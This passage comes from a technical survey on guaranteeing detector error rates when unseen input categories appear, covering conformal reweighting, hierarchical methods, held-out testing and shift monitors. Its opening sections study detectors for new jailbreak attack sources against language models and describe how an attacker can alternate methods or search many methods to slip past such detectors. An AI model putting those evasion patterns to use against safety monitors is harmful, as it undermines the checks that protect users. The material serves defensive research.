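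The tests used eleven attack methods and four language models, and held out one source at a time. Each stream had 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from the held-out one. The windowed version detected the new source in 45.8% of streams and the cumulative version in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source.

Longer memory helps because weak evidence adds up. When Qian and colleagues limited the cumulative version to ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%. But the cumulative version still counts old evidence after the attacker changes methods, whereas the windowed version uses only the last twelve prompts.

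An attacker can exploit the short window by alternating between new and known attacks. In a separate test of this pattern, the windowed version raised an alarm during 45% of the new source's turns when each turn lasted twelve prompts, but only 8% when each lasted three. It still raised at least one alarm during a new source's turn in 61% of the streams with three-prompt turns.

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 to test how useful an alarm would be. After an alarm, every later prompt goes to stricter review. MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors in the last section, alone stopped 39.7% of the attacks that originally succeeded. Assuming that the review always prevents the harmful response, adding the windowed version would raise this to 47.1%, and adding the cumulative version would raise it to 49.7%. However, only seven or eight of every 100 extra prompts sent to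 review were successful attacks that MTK had missed.

These streams contained only attack prompts, but a real chatbot's traffic is mostly benign. Benign prompts don't come from a known attack source either, so the test would need another detector to pick out suspected attacks first.

### Categories close to known ones

Detection rates varied widely between attack methods, which the averages don't show. For each held-out method, Qian and colleagues measured how far the average evidence against the nearest known source exceeded the alarm threshold. Across the eleven methods, this margin correlated at 0.98 with the windowed version's detection rate on shorter streams.

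Part of this correlation is built in, because the alarm and the margin depend on the same evidence. An operator also can't compute the margin in advance, since that requires prompts from the new source. But the correlation does show that a new source's distance from most known sources doesn't help if it is close to one of them.

A theorem in the same paper indicates how much more data a close source requires. Let Δ be the margin, K the number of known sources and b = ln(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration prompts per source. The windowed test detects the new source with probability at least 1 − η at any given time after the switch if its window contains at least

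W = (b² / 2Δ²) × ln(3K/η)

prompts, all of them from the new source. With ten known sources, 100 calibration prompts each and a target of 90%, a margin of 1 requires 61 prompts and a margin of 0.5 requires 243. Halving the margin quadruples the window. This bound is cautious, and the experiments used windows of only ten.

If the new source's p-values have the same distribution as a known source's, no test based on them can tell the two apart, however long the stream. The choice of representation therefore matters. Qian and colleagues compress the language model's internal representation before measuring distances, which can remove differences between sources. The windowed version detected 35% of new sources with 8 dimensions and 47% with 32. Increasing to 64 made no further difference.

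When a new category resembles a known one, the harm depends on which known category it resembles. A detector may not flag a new jailbreak as new if it resembles an old one, but a detector that catches the old one will often catch the new one too. A new image generator whose pictures resemble genuine photographs is worse for the newsroom, because the detector neither flags the pictures as new nor labels them correctly.

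### What a learner can and cannot guarantee

Theorists have asked whether better methods could remove this limit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) and its extended version (Fang and Li) study methods trained only on inputs from known categories. Both define the task as learnable if there is one method whose error approaches the best achievable error as the training data grow, in every situation the assumptions allow.

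If inputs from unknown categories may overlap with known ones, detecting them is not learnable in general. The best decision in the region of overlap depends on how many unknown inputs fall there, and the training data contain none. Fang and Li prove a similar result for AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks unknown inputs against known ones, so the failure can be in the ranking itself.

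Even when overlap is forbidden, the standard fully connected neural networks they analyse can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find favourable cases, such as images whose content and style differ clearly from the known ones. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Fang and Li require a single sample size that is large enough for every situation. In reply, Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a more lenient definition, "non-uniform" learning, in which the method may collect as many known examples as the particular situation requires. The table gives their results for inputs described by at least two numbers.

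| Assumption about known and new inputs | Learnable if the sample size may vary? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | yes | yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of the two groups varies smoothly | yes | yes, under the same condition |
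| They do not overlap, and the known inputs have a density and fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | yes | no |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture in the earlier work. However many examples of known categories a method has seen, a new category can still lie between them. Limiting how complicated the possible boundaries can be is enough to make learning possible in ordinary classification, but Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is not enough when a detector must also recognise new categories.

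The simple method behind the second row accepts an input if it lies within τ of some known example and flags it otherwise. No new input can lie that close, so the method never misses one. At first it also flags many known inputs, but these false alarms become rarer as known examples fill in the region.

However, the operator must know τ, and cannot learn from known examples how close the next category will come. The detector must also be able to measure the distance. Garov and Chaudhuri name ImageNet-O, a set of pictures from outside ImageNet's classes, as a benchmark with this kind of separation. When Narasimhan and colleagues added an unfamiliarity score to the confidence of an ImageNet classifier, the better of their two scores reduced the average cost on five of eight sets of unfamiliar pictures, but raised it from 0.325 to 0.378 on ImageNet-O.

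## Which corrections restore a guarantee, and what do they cost?

A filter for unfamiliar inputs leaves the guarantee unchanged and tries to screen out inputs from new categories. An operator can also change the guarantee itself by replacing the assumption that nothing has changed since calibration with a weaker one. Some corrections require the operator to know how the mixture of inputs has changed, while others need only a limit on the share of inputs from new categories or a large enough sample of past categories. All of them reduce coverage, require labelled data, or both.

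### Reweighting the calibration data

If the newsroom receives the same kinds of picture in June as in spring, but in different proportions, it can make its spring pictures count in June's proportions. Each picture x gets the weight

w(x) = (density of x in deployment) / (density of x in calibration)

and the newsroom estimates the selective risk at a threshold as

R̂ = (total weight of pictures answered wrongly) / (total weight of pictures answered)

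*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced such weights for prediction sets.

Suppose 5 of the 200 spring pictures came from a generator that supplies 10% of the June submissions. Each of the five gets a weight of 0.10/0.025 = 4, and each of the others gets 0.90/0.975 = 0.92. The newsroom then has only five pictures to represent a tenth of its June submissions, and a mistake on one of them counts more than four times as much as a mistake on any other picture.

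The version for prediction sets includes a safeguard against very large weights, which the estimate of selective risk lacks. It gives the new input its own share of the total weight, w(x)/(Σwᵢ + w(x)), and assigns that share the worst possible score. If the share exceeds α, the set contains every label. With 200 calibration pictures whose weights add up to 200 and α = 0.10, this happens to any input with a weight above about 22.

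Suppose the new generator supplies 5% of the June pictures and none of the spring ones, while the other pictures keep their old proportions. Every spring picture then gets a weight of 0.95, and this common factor cancels, so the estimate and the threshold don't change. The corrected certificate holds for the 95% of June pictures that come from other sources and doesn't cover the new generator's pictures. The average weight of 0.95, instead of 1, shows that 5% of the June population is missing from the spring pictures, but an operator who rescales the weights to average 1 will not see this.

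### A certificate that can refuse

*Certify or Refuse*, like Yu and Liu's certificate, guarantees a minimum coverage β as well as limiting selective risk, but it does so for traffic whose mixture has changed. The operator receives either a refusal or a threshold meant to keep selective risk at most α and coverage at least β on the new traffic. The probability of receiving a threshold that violates either bound is at most δ.

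A promised error rate can conflict with a promised coverage, the share of pictures the detector answers. Suppose that in June the detector would be wrong about 2% of the 60% of pictures it finds easiest, and about 30% of the others. At a coverage c above 0.60, its mistakes make up 0.012 + 0.30(c − 0.60) of all pictures, which keeps the error rate among answered pictures within 10% until c reaches 0.84. A newsroom that asks for 80% coverage can therefore get a certificate, but one that insists on 90% should be refused, however much data it has. Asking for 82% instead of 80% halves the distance to the limit and requires about four times as much data.

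The procedure uses labelled calibration data for the risk and unlabelled deployment data for the coverage. Its practical version sorts inputs into cells that the operator has fixed in advance and assumes that only the proportions of the cells change:

1. Estimate each cell's weight by dividing its share of deployment inputs by its share of calibration inputs.
2. For each threshold, compute an upper bound on the weighted average of S × (L − α), where S is 1 for an answer and 0 for an abstention, and L is 1 for a mistake. This average is at most zero exactly when selective risk is at most α.
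3. Require the bound to lie below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the estimated weights.
4. Compute a lower bound on deployment coverage and require it to be at least β.
5. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, return the one with the highest coverage bound. If none passes, refuse.

The procedure certifies far fewer thresholds when it has to estimate the weights. In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a threshold in 583 with the exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. It kept to the promised error rate in both cases, whereas a plug-in method without this guarantee had statistically significant violations in 662 settings. *Certify or Refuse* also proves that if an operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can be relied on to certify every feasible case, whatever the sample size.

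On real data, the procedure did not certify a question-answering system moving from SQuAD to NewsQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets that Kamath and colleagues had used. According to a later diagnosis, the achievable coverage was below the required minimum.

A category absent from calibration still breaks the guarantee, which assumes a fixed upper limit on the weights. A refusal is not a reliable sign that this has happened. If a new generator's pictures fall into an existing cell, the detector's answers to them count towards coverage, but the mistakes among those answers cannot be detected from any labelled picture.

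*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) also controls the risk among the cases a system accepts, and it handles losses of any size. According to *Certify or Refuse*, the first paper's method extends to covariate shift but does not certify a minimum coverage.

### A category that was rare in calibration

Priye and colleagues measured the drawbacks of reweighting when a category becomes more common. Their classifiers sorted virtual assistant requests from the CLINC dataset. In the calibration pool, 6.25% of requests were out of scope (they matched none of the supported intents), so the category was rare but not absent. The researchers aimed for at least 90% of answers to be correct.

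When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of the old policy's answers were correct. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised this to 93.5%, with coverage of 45.5%. When another classifier estimated the weights, coverage was 68.7%, but only 86.7% of answers were correct, which missed the target.

Some loss of coverage was unavoidable. If every answer to an out-of-scope request is wrong, even an ideal classifier could answer at most 0.70/0.90 = 78% of requests within the budget. Imperfect ranking accounts for some of the remaining loss, and the shortage of calibration data probably does too.

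The exact correction used rejection sampling, which discards calibration examples at random until the rest have the deployment proportions. To raise the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30%, it can keep all the out-of-scope requests but only 16% of the others, or about 21% of the pool in total. In general, it keeps a share p/q of the data, where p is the growing category's share in calibration and q its share in deployment. If the category had made up 1% of the pool, only 3.3% of the data would have remained, and if it had been absent, none would have.

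Reweighting by inputs also fails when the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning a fraction of confident correct answers into errors. The input densities didn't change, so every weight was 1. A new generator whose pictures look exactly like genuine ones to the detector would have a similar effect.

Only new labels helped. When 5% of these answers became errors, recalibrating on newly labelled requests raised the share of correct answers to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage, to 51.7%. When 10% became errors, no repetition produced a certificate. This is expected with a 10% error budget, because errors spread evenly over the confident answers use up the whole budget at every threshold. The change was also hard to detect. A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the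 time.

### Allowing for any change of a limited size

Instead of weights, robust methods require only a limit on how much the population may change. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets that are valid for every population within a chosen distance of the calibration population. They also develop ways to estimate how large that distance needs to be.

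The choice of distance determines whether a limit on distribution shift can include a new category. Total variation is the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. If a category of share ε joins an otherwise unchanged mixture and doesn't overlap with it, this distance is exactly ε. Other common measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depend on the density ratio in a way that makes them infinite when deployment contains inputs that calibration could not have produced, so no finite limit on them includes the new category.

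*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which studies how to predict whether a system will violate its specification, gives the worst case under total variation. An event with probability β in calibration has a probability of at least max(0, β − ε) in deployment. If ε is 0.05, prediction sets with 90% set coverage in spring keep at least 85% in June. To keep 90% in June, the newsroom must aim for 95% in spring. If ε is 0.10, it must aim for 100%, which means always returning both labels.

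Selective risk can rise by more than ε, because it is a share of answers only. In the worst case, all answers to new inputs are wrong. If the detector answers a share a of them, the condition for an overrun from the third section gives a stricter limit for the old categories:

R ≤ α − εa(1 − α) / [(1 − ε)C]

The table applies both results to a new category that the detector always answers (a = 1), with targets of 90% set coverage and 10% selective risk.

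| Share of new category | Set coverage needed on old inputs | Selective risk allowed on old inputs, C = 0.80 | Selective risk allowed on old inputs, C = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 8.9% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 4.1% | impossible |
| 10% | 100% | impossible | impossible |

As the last column shows, abstaining more on old inputs does not help if the new ones still get answers.

A filter makes the robust promise easier to keep by reducing a. With the filter from the last section's example, which catches 90% of new inputs, the detector can have a selective risk as high as 8.6% on the old categories and keep the promise even when 10% of inputs are new. The operator still needs good reason to believe that the filter will catch 90% of the next category.

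Methods that protect against the worst case are often too conservative to use. In the *Certify or Refuse* audit, a distributionally robust method certified none of the 1,024 settings. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) makes this protection less conservative by treating changes in the inputs separately from changes in the labels given the inputs. A single limit on both together must cover combinations that the operator may be able to rule out.

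### Giving recent data more weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of set coverage without assuming anything about how the data arose. The operator fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration point in advance, giving higher weights to points that probably resemble the next input. The loss of set coverage is then at most

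Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes, in total variation, when calibration point i and the new input trade places.

If inputs are independent and a new category has share ε, dᵢ is at most 2ε − ε². With equal weights and ε = 0.05, Barber and colleagues' general bound therefore guarantees only about 80% set coverage instead of 90%. The robust bound is tighter in this case, at 85%, but it requires exchangeable calibration data. The general bound also covers data that drift or depend on each other. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends Barber and colleagues' approach from set coverage to other risks.

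These figures are averages over all June inputs. For an input that certainly comes from a new, non-overlapping generator, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee, as the two-worlds argument also shows.

Barber and colleagues' weights become useful once labelled examples of the new category start to arrive. If each step into the past multiplies a point's weight by ρ, and k labelled points have arrived since the traffic changed, the loss of set coverage is at most ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, bringing this bound below 5 percentage points takes about 300 new labelled points. With ρ = 0.95, 59 are enough, but the calibration weights then add up to only about 19, so the threshold depends on very few points.

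In a simulation with two abrupt changes and a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered the correct answer an average of 83.5% of the time. Weights with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage to 88.4% and made the prediction intervals 14% wider. Each correct answer was available before the next prediction, which would not be possible for most of a newsroom's pictures.

The same paper contains a much more favourable bound that is easy to misapply. It limits the error rate to α/(1 − ε), or 10.5% for α = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, where ε is the share of contaminated calibration data and the new input comes from the clean population. When a category is missing from calibration, the contamination is in the new inputs instead, and this bound becomes infinite.

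### Treating categories as the sample

Other methods assume that the categories themselves are random draws from one population. If the newsroom can treat its known generators and the next one this way, the differences among the known generators indicate how much the next one may differ. The sample size is then the number of generators, regardless of how many pictures each one supplies.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) developed this approach in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* for data such as repeated measurements on patients. In their simplest method, the newsroom would draw one picture at random from each generator. These pictures are exchangeable with one picture from a new generator, so ordinary conformal prediction works, but the method discards most of the data. Repeating the draw many times uses more of the data, but the theorem then guarantees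 coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% when the nominal level is 90%. In practice, coverage was close to the nominal level.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every observation and keep the full guarantee. They assume that the groups are exchangeable and that the observations within each group are exchangeable. Each of the K calibration groups gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its observations, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score with at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it. It is finite only if K/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − α, so a 90% guarantee requires at least nine groups. With seven, such as the generators in Zhou and Wang's image data, the highest possible guarantee is 87.5%.

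This guarantee is an average over possible new groups, so a method could satisfy it by covering every picture from nine out of ten generators and none from the tenth. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) instead guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sets contain the true answer for at least 1 − α of the observations from the new group.

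For a newsroom with 19 known generators that wants to catch 90% of a new generator's fakes with 90% probability, their method amounts to the following:

1. For each generator, find the highest threshold that still catches 90% of its fakes, with a small correction for sample size.
2. Sort the 19 thresholds.
3. Use the second lowest for everything.

The new generator has a threshold of its own that would catch 90% of its fakes. By exchangeability, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the newsroom adds it to the list. The rule fails only if the new threshold takes one of the two lowest places, which has probability 2/20 = 10%. With nine generators, the newsroom would have to use the lowest threshold.

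The same reasoning applies to the strictest-group rule that Zhou and Wang tested. If groups are exchangeable and the operator knows each group's safe threshold, a new group has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of needing a stricter threshold than all K known groups. With three known groups, that chance is at most 25%.

Duchi and colleagues tested their methods on brain-chemistry measurements from different electrodes and on species classification, and found that the methods can be too cautious because the prediction sets have to be large enough for difficult groups even when the new group is easy. Resizing the sets with a small amount of information from the new group made them smaller. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also covers cases in which some observations from the new group are already available. Both approaches are closer to ordinary recalibration, since they use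 data that exist only after the category has appeared.

These guarantees concern set coverage or, in the newsroom example, the miss rate. Selective risk is harder to guarantee because it also depends on how common the new category is and how many of its inputs the detector answers. Recent work on selective risk for groups mostly concerns groups the operator has already named. Salem and colleagues arrange known groups in a hierarchy. If a small group has too little data for a certificate, its inputs use the threshold of the larger group that contains it. The larger group receives only inputs its subgroups declined to answer, which tend to be harder, so Salem and colleagues calibrate its threshold only on such inputs. An unseen subgroup could use the same fallback, but the certificate would cover only the inputs that known subgroups declined to answer.

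### Counting categories without an overrun

A simpler method works for any error rate, including selective risk. The operator fixes a threshold, tests it separately on K categories that played no part in choosing it, and counts the overruns. If a share b of all possible categories would cause an overrun, the chance of seeing none among K random ones is (1 − b)^K. This is the zero-error formula from the first section, with categories in place of pictures. At 90% confidence, the largest share compatible with no overruns is

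b = 1 − 0.1^(1/K)

| Categories tested, all without an overrun | Share of new categories that may still overrun |
|---|---|
| 3 | 54% |
| 7 | 28% |
| 22 | 10% |
| 45 | 5% |

Seven generators or machine types are therefore far too few to show that overruns are rare, even if the detector passes every test. One overrun among the seven raises the upper limit on the share of new categories that overrun from 28% to 45%. To show that this share is at most 10%, an operator needs to test 22 categories if none overruns and 38 if one does. In the Android malware test described earlier, the detector missed 7 of 54 families entirely, so at the same confidence, up to about 21% of new families could escape it completely.

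The table assumes that the operator knows for certain whether each category overran, but finite samples leave some doubt. If a category passes when the detector makes no mistakes in 29 answers, a category with a selective risk above 10% passes less than 5% of the time. The required number of categories then rises only from 22 to 24, for a total of 696 labelled answers. But a category with an acceptable risk of 5% would pass this test only 23% of the time. A realistic test has to allow some mistakes and needs many more answers from each category.

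The limit also applies to the share of new categories that cause an overrun, not to their share of traffic. If one new category in ten causes an overrun and it becomes the most popular image generator, most of the newsroom's fakes may come from it.

### Whether the next category resembles the last ones

Every method that samples categories assumes that the next category comes from the same population as those already tested. Related categories weaken this assumption, because the newsroom may learn little more from five versions of one image generator than from one. The 22 categories in the table have to be independent draws.

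Attackers deliberately break the assumption that new categories arise at random. If a detector misses 5% of all possible new jailbreak methods, a randomly chosen method has a 5% chance of evading it, but an attacker who can try 50 independent methods has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker then uses that method repeatedly and may share it with others. Because the attacker chose the new category by searching for weaknesses, the detector's results on earlier categories do not limit how often attacks in that category succeed.

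New technology can break the assumption that future generators will resemble the tested ones, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Xu and colleagues found that image detectors performed worse on more recently released generators. An operator who tested 45 generators in 2023 and found none that exceeded the promised error rate could have put an upper limit of 5% on the share of new generators that would exceed it, but that limit would apply only to generators like those of 2023.

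## How can an overrun be found before and after deployment?

An operator needs to test the detector on held-out categories before deployment and check its answers afterwards, because the next category may differ from past ones.

### Leaving categories out

The newsroom can simulate the arrival of a new generator with the labelled pictures it already has. It leaves out one of its seven known generators, sets the threshold on genuine pictures and fakes from the other six, and tests that threshold on different genuine pictures mixed with fakes from the generator it left out. It repeats this for every generator, then for pairs and larger groups. With only 7 single generators, 21 pairs and 35 triples, it can test them all.

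Each test on a single missing category shows how often the detector answers and how often those answers are wrong. The overrun condition from the third section then gives the share of traffic at which that category would exceed the error budget. Suppose coverage is 0.80, selective risk is 5% and the budget is 10%. If the detector passes 60% of a missing generator's fakes as genuine and abstains on the rest, that generator exceeds the budget once it supplies 6.9% of all pictures.

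Holding out larger groups of categories from calibration matters because several hard ones may be missing at once. In Zhou and Wang's image experiment, certified thresholds exceeded their promised error rates only when calibration lacked at least two of the three hardest generators, so holding out one generator at a time might have missed the problem.

Each grouped split needs a matching random split of the same data, with the same sample sizes and share of fakes. If the threshold also overruns too often on the random split, the missing category isn't the only cause, and the code may be faulty. For example, the betting bound that Zhou and Wang used requires the calibration results to be in an order that doesn't depend on the data, so sorting them by score would invalidate it. A random split can expose this kind of mistake. With δ = 0.1, a correct procedure would overrun in 10 or more of 50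 independent runs less than 3% of the time. The comparison is informative only if the detector answers a reasonable share of inputs.

Related inputs also have to stay on the same side of a split. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026), which tests detectors of fake speech on held-out families of fakes, reports no reused speakers or audio files among 40,000 examples. But the data identified sources only by collection, so the check could not rule out shared prompts, channels or recording sources.

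### What to report

Zhou and Wang recommend stating the type of bound, δ and how the data were split, and releasing the detector's scores so that others can repeat the test. For unseen categories, a useful report contains the following:

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The budget and its denominator | A 5% limit means different things for benign inputs, harmful inputs and answers |
| δ and the type of bound | They separate a certified threshold from one that merely looked good |
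| Coverage beside every error rate | A detector can meet a budget by answering almost nothing |
| Coverage and selective risk for each held-out category | An average can hide a category that fails |
| The worst category and its number of labelled answers | An operator may meet that category in large numbers |
| Results on the matching random split | They show how often the threshold overruns without a new category |
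| Confidence intervals that count categories or recordings | Thousands of inputs may come from only a few independent sources |

The worst category's error rate needs to be reported with its sample size, because chance alone can make a category look bad. If a detector has a true selective risk of 5% on each of ten categories, and the operator checks 100 answers from each, there is a 75% chance that at least one category will show an error rate of 8% or more. A fresh sample from the apparent worst category can show whether it is really worse.

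Repeating the splits does not add categories. If 100 splits of seven generators produce no overruns, a calculation that treats the splits as independent puts the overrun rate below 2.3% with 90% confidence, but seven generators can only support a limit of 28%, as the last section showed. In the LiDAR study, counting frames likewise made the evidence look far more conclusive than counting the recordings they came from.

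### Monitoring coverage without labels

After deployment, unlabelled inputs are plentiful, and a monitor can compare them with the calibration data. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a monitor from coverage. It works as follows:

1. Choose ten target coverages between 10% and 100%.
2. For each target, use unlabelled source data to find a confidence threshold and a lower bound on the true coverage at that threshold.
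3. Apply all ten thresholds to a window of recent inputs and measure the coverage at each.
4. Wherever coverage falls to or below its bound, record the shortfall. Average the shortfalls over the ten thresholds, counting zero where there is none.
5. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds the average significantly above zero.

The second step uses a binary search like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, with a failure probability of 1%, but it computes a binomial lower bound on coverage instead of an upper bound on risk.

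That 1% does not limit false alarms, because the bound applies to the true coverage, not the coverage observed in a small window. With 49,000 source images, the bound lies within about 0.7 percentage points of the coverage observed on them. If the true coverage is 50%, the coverage observed in a window of 50 inputs has a standard deviation of 7 points, so it falls to or below the bound about half the time even without a shift. The t-test then treats 500 values from 50 inputs as independent. *SHIFT-JEV* sets the alarm levels for its own monitors more safely, using simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger an alarm.

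Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead measured how well the monitor ranks shifted windows above normal ones. With a ResNet50 image classifier and windows of 50 images, its AUROC averaged 0.95 over many shifts, compared with at most 0.87 for the rival methods. For two of the shifts, the next table compares the monitor with a statistical test on embeddings, the network's internal representations of the images. "New objects" are ImageNet-O pictures of things outside the classifier's known classes.

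| Window size | New objects, coverage monitor | New objects, embedding test | Slight zoom-out, coverage monitor | Slight zoom-out, embedding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

The embedding test did better with small windows on new objects, the shift most like an unseen category. The coverage monitor did better on the zoomed-out pictures, but that shift lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, so a nearly harmless change can set off an alarm.

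These windows contained only shifted images, whereas a new category usually makes up a small part of traffic. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) varies the share of shifted inputs and reports that eight inputs are enough to recognise a window when all of them are shifted. If a new category makes up 5% of traffic and the detector abstains on all of it, coverage falls from 0.80 to 0.76. A one-sided test at the 5% significance level needs about 650 inputs for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

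### Shifts that the monitor misses

The coverage monitor raises an alarm only when coverage falls. If a new generator supplies a tenth of the pictures and the newsroom's detector confidently labels all of them genuine, coverage rises from 0.80 to 0.82 and the monitor raises no alarm. A monitor that also checked for increases could detect this generator, but not a category whose scores are distributed like those of familiar inputs.

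A monitor that uses no labels cannot detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in a simulation where such a change left every monitored quantity unchanged.

### Newer monitors

Later research has mainly improved the control of false alarms and the range of detectable shifts. Combining signals helps, as the table suggests. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), monitors of a model's outputs caught fewer than 25% of changes in how mammograms were acquired, while monitors of image features caught fewer than half of the changes in disease prevalence. A combination detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time with 1,000 images.

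Several newer monitors replace the fixed window with betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on whether the next score will be high or low compared with a reference sample. If nothing has changed, no bet gains money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every input. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) applies this idea to a classifier's uncertainty.

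Early betting-based monitors lost money while the data stayed normal and then reacted slowly when it shifted. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, spread the starting money over bettors that begin at different times. After 8,000 normal images, their monitor needed a median of 51 severely corrupted images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for an earlier method. Their monitor still fails if the chosen score doesn't reveal the shift.

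Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found that monitors that bet only on higher or lower scores detected almost nothing in 1,000 observations when scores spread out in both directions but their centre stayed the same. Adding a bet on the spread led to detection in nearly every run. Kuang and Xia also prove that a small calibration set limits any monitor that makes no assumptions about the distribution. If normally distributed scores shift by 0.2 standard deviations and the operator has 100 calibration scores, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit has at most a 64% chance of ever detecting the shift. Collecting more new inputs cannot remove this limit, because they add no information about the old distribution.

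Other monitors are designed to ignore harmless shifts. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the detector's errors, and raise an alarm when it flags too many inputs. Their limit on false alarms assumes that inputs wrongly flagged as errors don't become more common. A new phone could break this assumption if the second model flagged its pictures even though the detector was right about them. A new generator could instead cause errors that the second model misses. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models for the same purpose, and its guarantees also depend on assumptions.

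### Auditing the answers

To measure selective risk directly, the newsroom has to draw a random sample of the pictures its detector called genuine and find out which are fake. If the budget is α and the true selective risk is R, a one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of finding the overrun with about

n = [1.645√(α(1 − α)) + 0.842√(R(1 − R))]² / (R − α)²

labelled answers. This is a normal approximation. For a budget of 5%, it gives the following numbers.

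| True selective risk | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22 |
| 15% | 44 |
| 10% | 150 |
| 8% | 383 |
| 7% | 822 |
| 6% | 3,118 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic. With 150 labels, an exact test signals an overrun at 13 or more mistakes and has a 75% chance of detecting a risk of 10%.

The number of labels needed to find an overrun grows roughly with the inverse square of the excess, so small overruns take far more labels to find than large ones. If the newsroom's detector answers 800 pictures a week and someone checks 20 of them, collecting 150 labels takes seven and a half weeks. At a selective risk of 10%, the detector makes about 600 mistakes in that time, twice as many as the promised error rate allows.

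### Sampling a suspected category

An alarm that works without labels can show where to look, so that the audit needs far fewer labels. Suppose a cluster of unfamiliar pictures makes up 10% of the answers, and 55% of those answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall error rate is 10%, and a random sample of 150 answers contains only about 15 from the cluster. If the newsroom samples the cluster alone, five labels are usually enough to detect the higher error rate. The chance of two or more mistakes among the five is 2.3% at an error rate of 5%, and 87% at an error rate of 55%.

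The newsroom has to choose the cluster before seeing any labels. If it tested 20 harmless clusters this way, it would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, so it needs a stricter test for each cluster.

Five labels from the cluster also don't measure the overall risk. To estimate that, the newsroom samples answers from inside and outside the cluster and weights each group's error rate by its share of all answers. If about a fifth of the labels come from the cluster, the newsroom needs a third fewer labels than it would with a purely random sample of the same precision. If half of the labels came from the cluster and the newsroom left out the weights, the estimated error rate would be about 30% instead of 10%.

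### Checking after every label

An operator who wants to stop an audit as soon as the evidence is clear may test after every label. If the true risk is exactly at the budget, repeating an ordinary 5% test this way will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) developed sequential tests that avoid this problem.

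A simple version uses betting. For a 5% budget, the newsroom starts with one unit of money, doubles it after every mistake, multiplies it by 0.947 after every correct answer, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. If each answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units takes about 160 labels on average at a true risk of 10%, and about 35 at 20%. The newsroom doesn't have to guess the size of the overrun in advance, and five mistakes in a row at the start are enough for an alarm. Small increases still take a long time to find, as Priye and colleagues observed with their labelled monitor.

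Podkopaev and Ramdas's test compares a lower bound on the average risk since deployment with an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance. This average reacts slowly to late changes. If the first 1,000 answers have a risk of 5% and later ones 10%, the average passes 6% only after another 250 answers, even with perfect measurement. Averaging over only recent answers avoids this delay but uses fewer labels.

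Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate more precisely from the same number of human labels. A second model labels many extra inputs, and the human labels are used to correct its bias. For example, if the second model finds an error rate of 4% on a large sample, but 5% on the human-labelled inputs, where people find 9%, the corrected estimate is 4 + (9 − 5) = 8%. The estimate stays unbiased even if the second model is poor.

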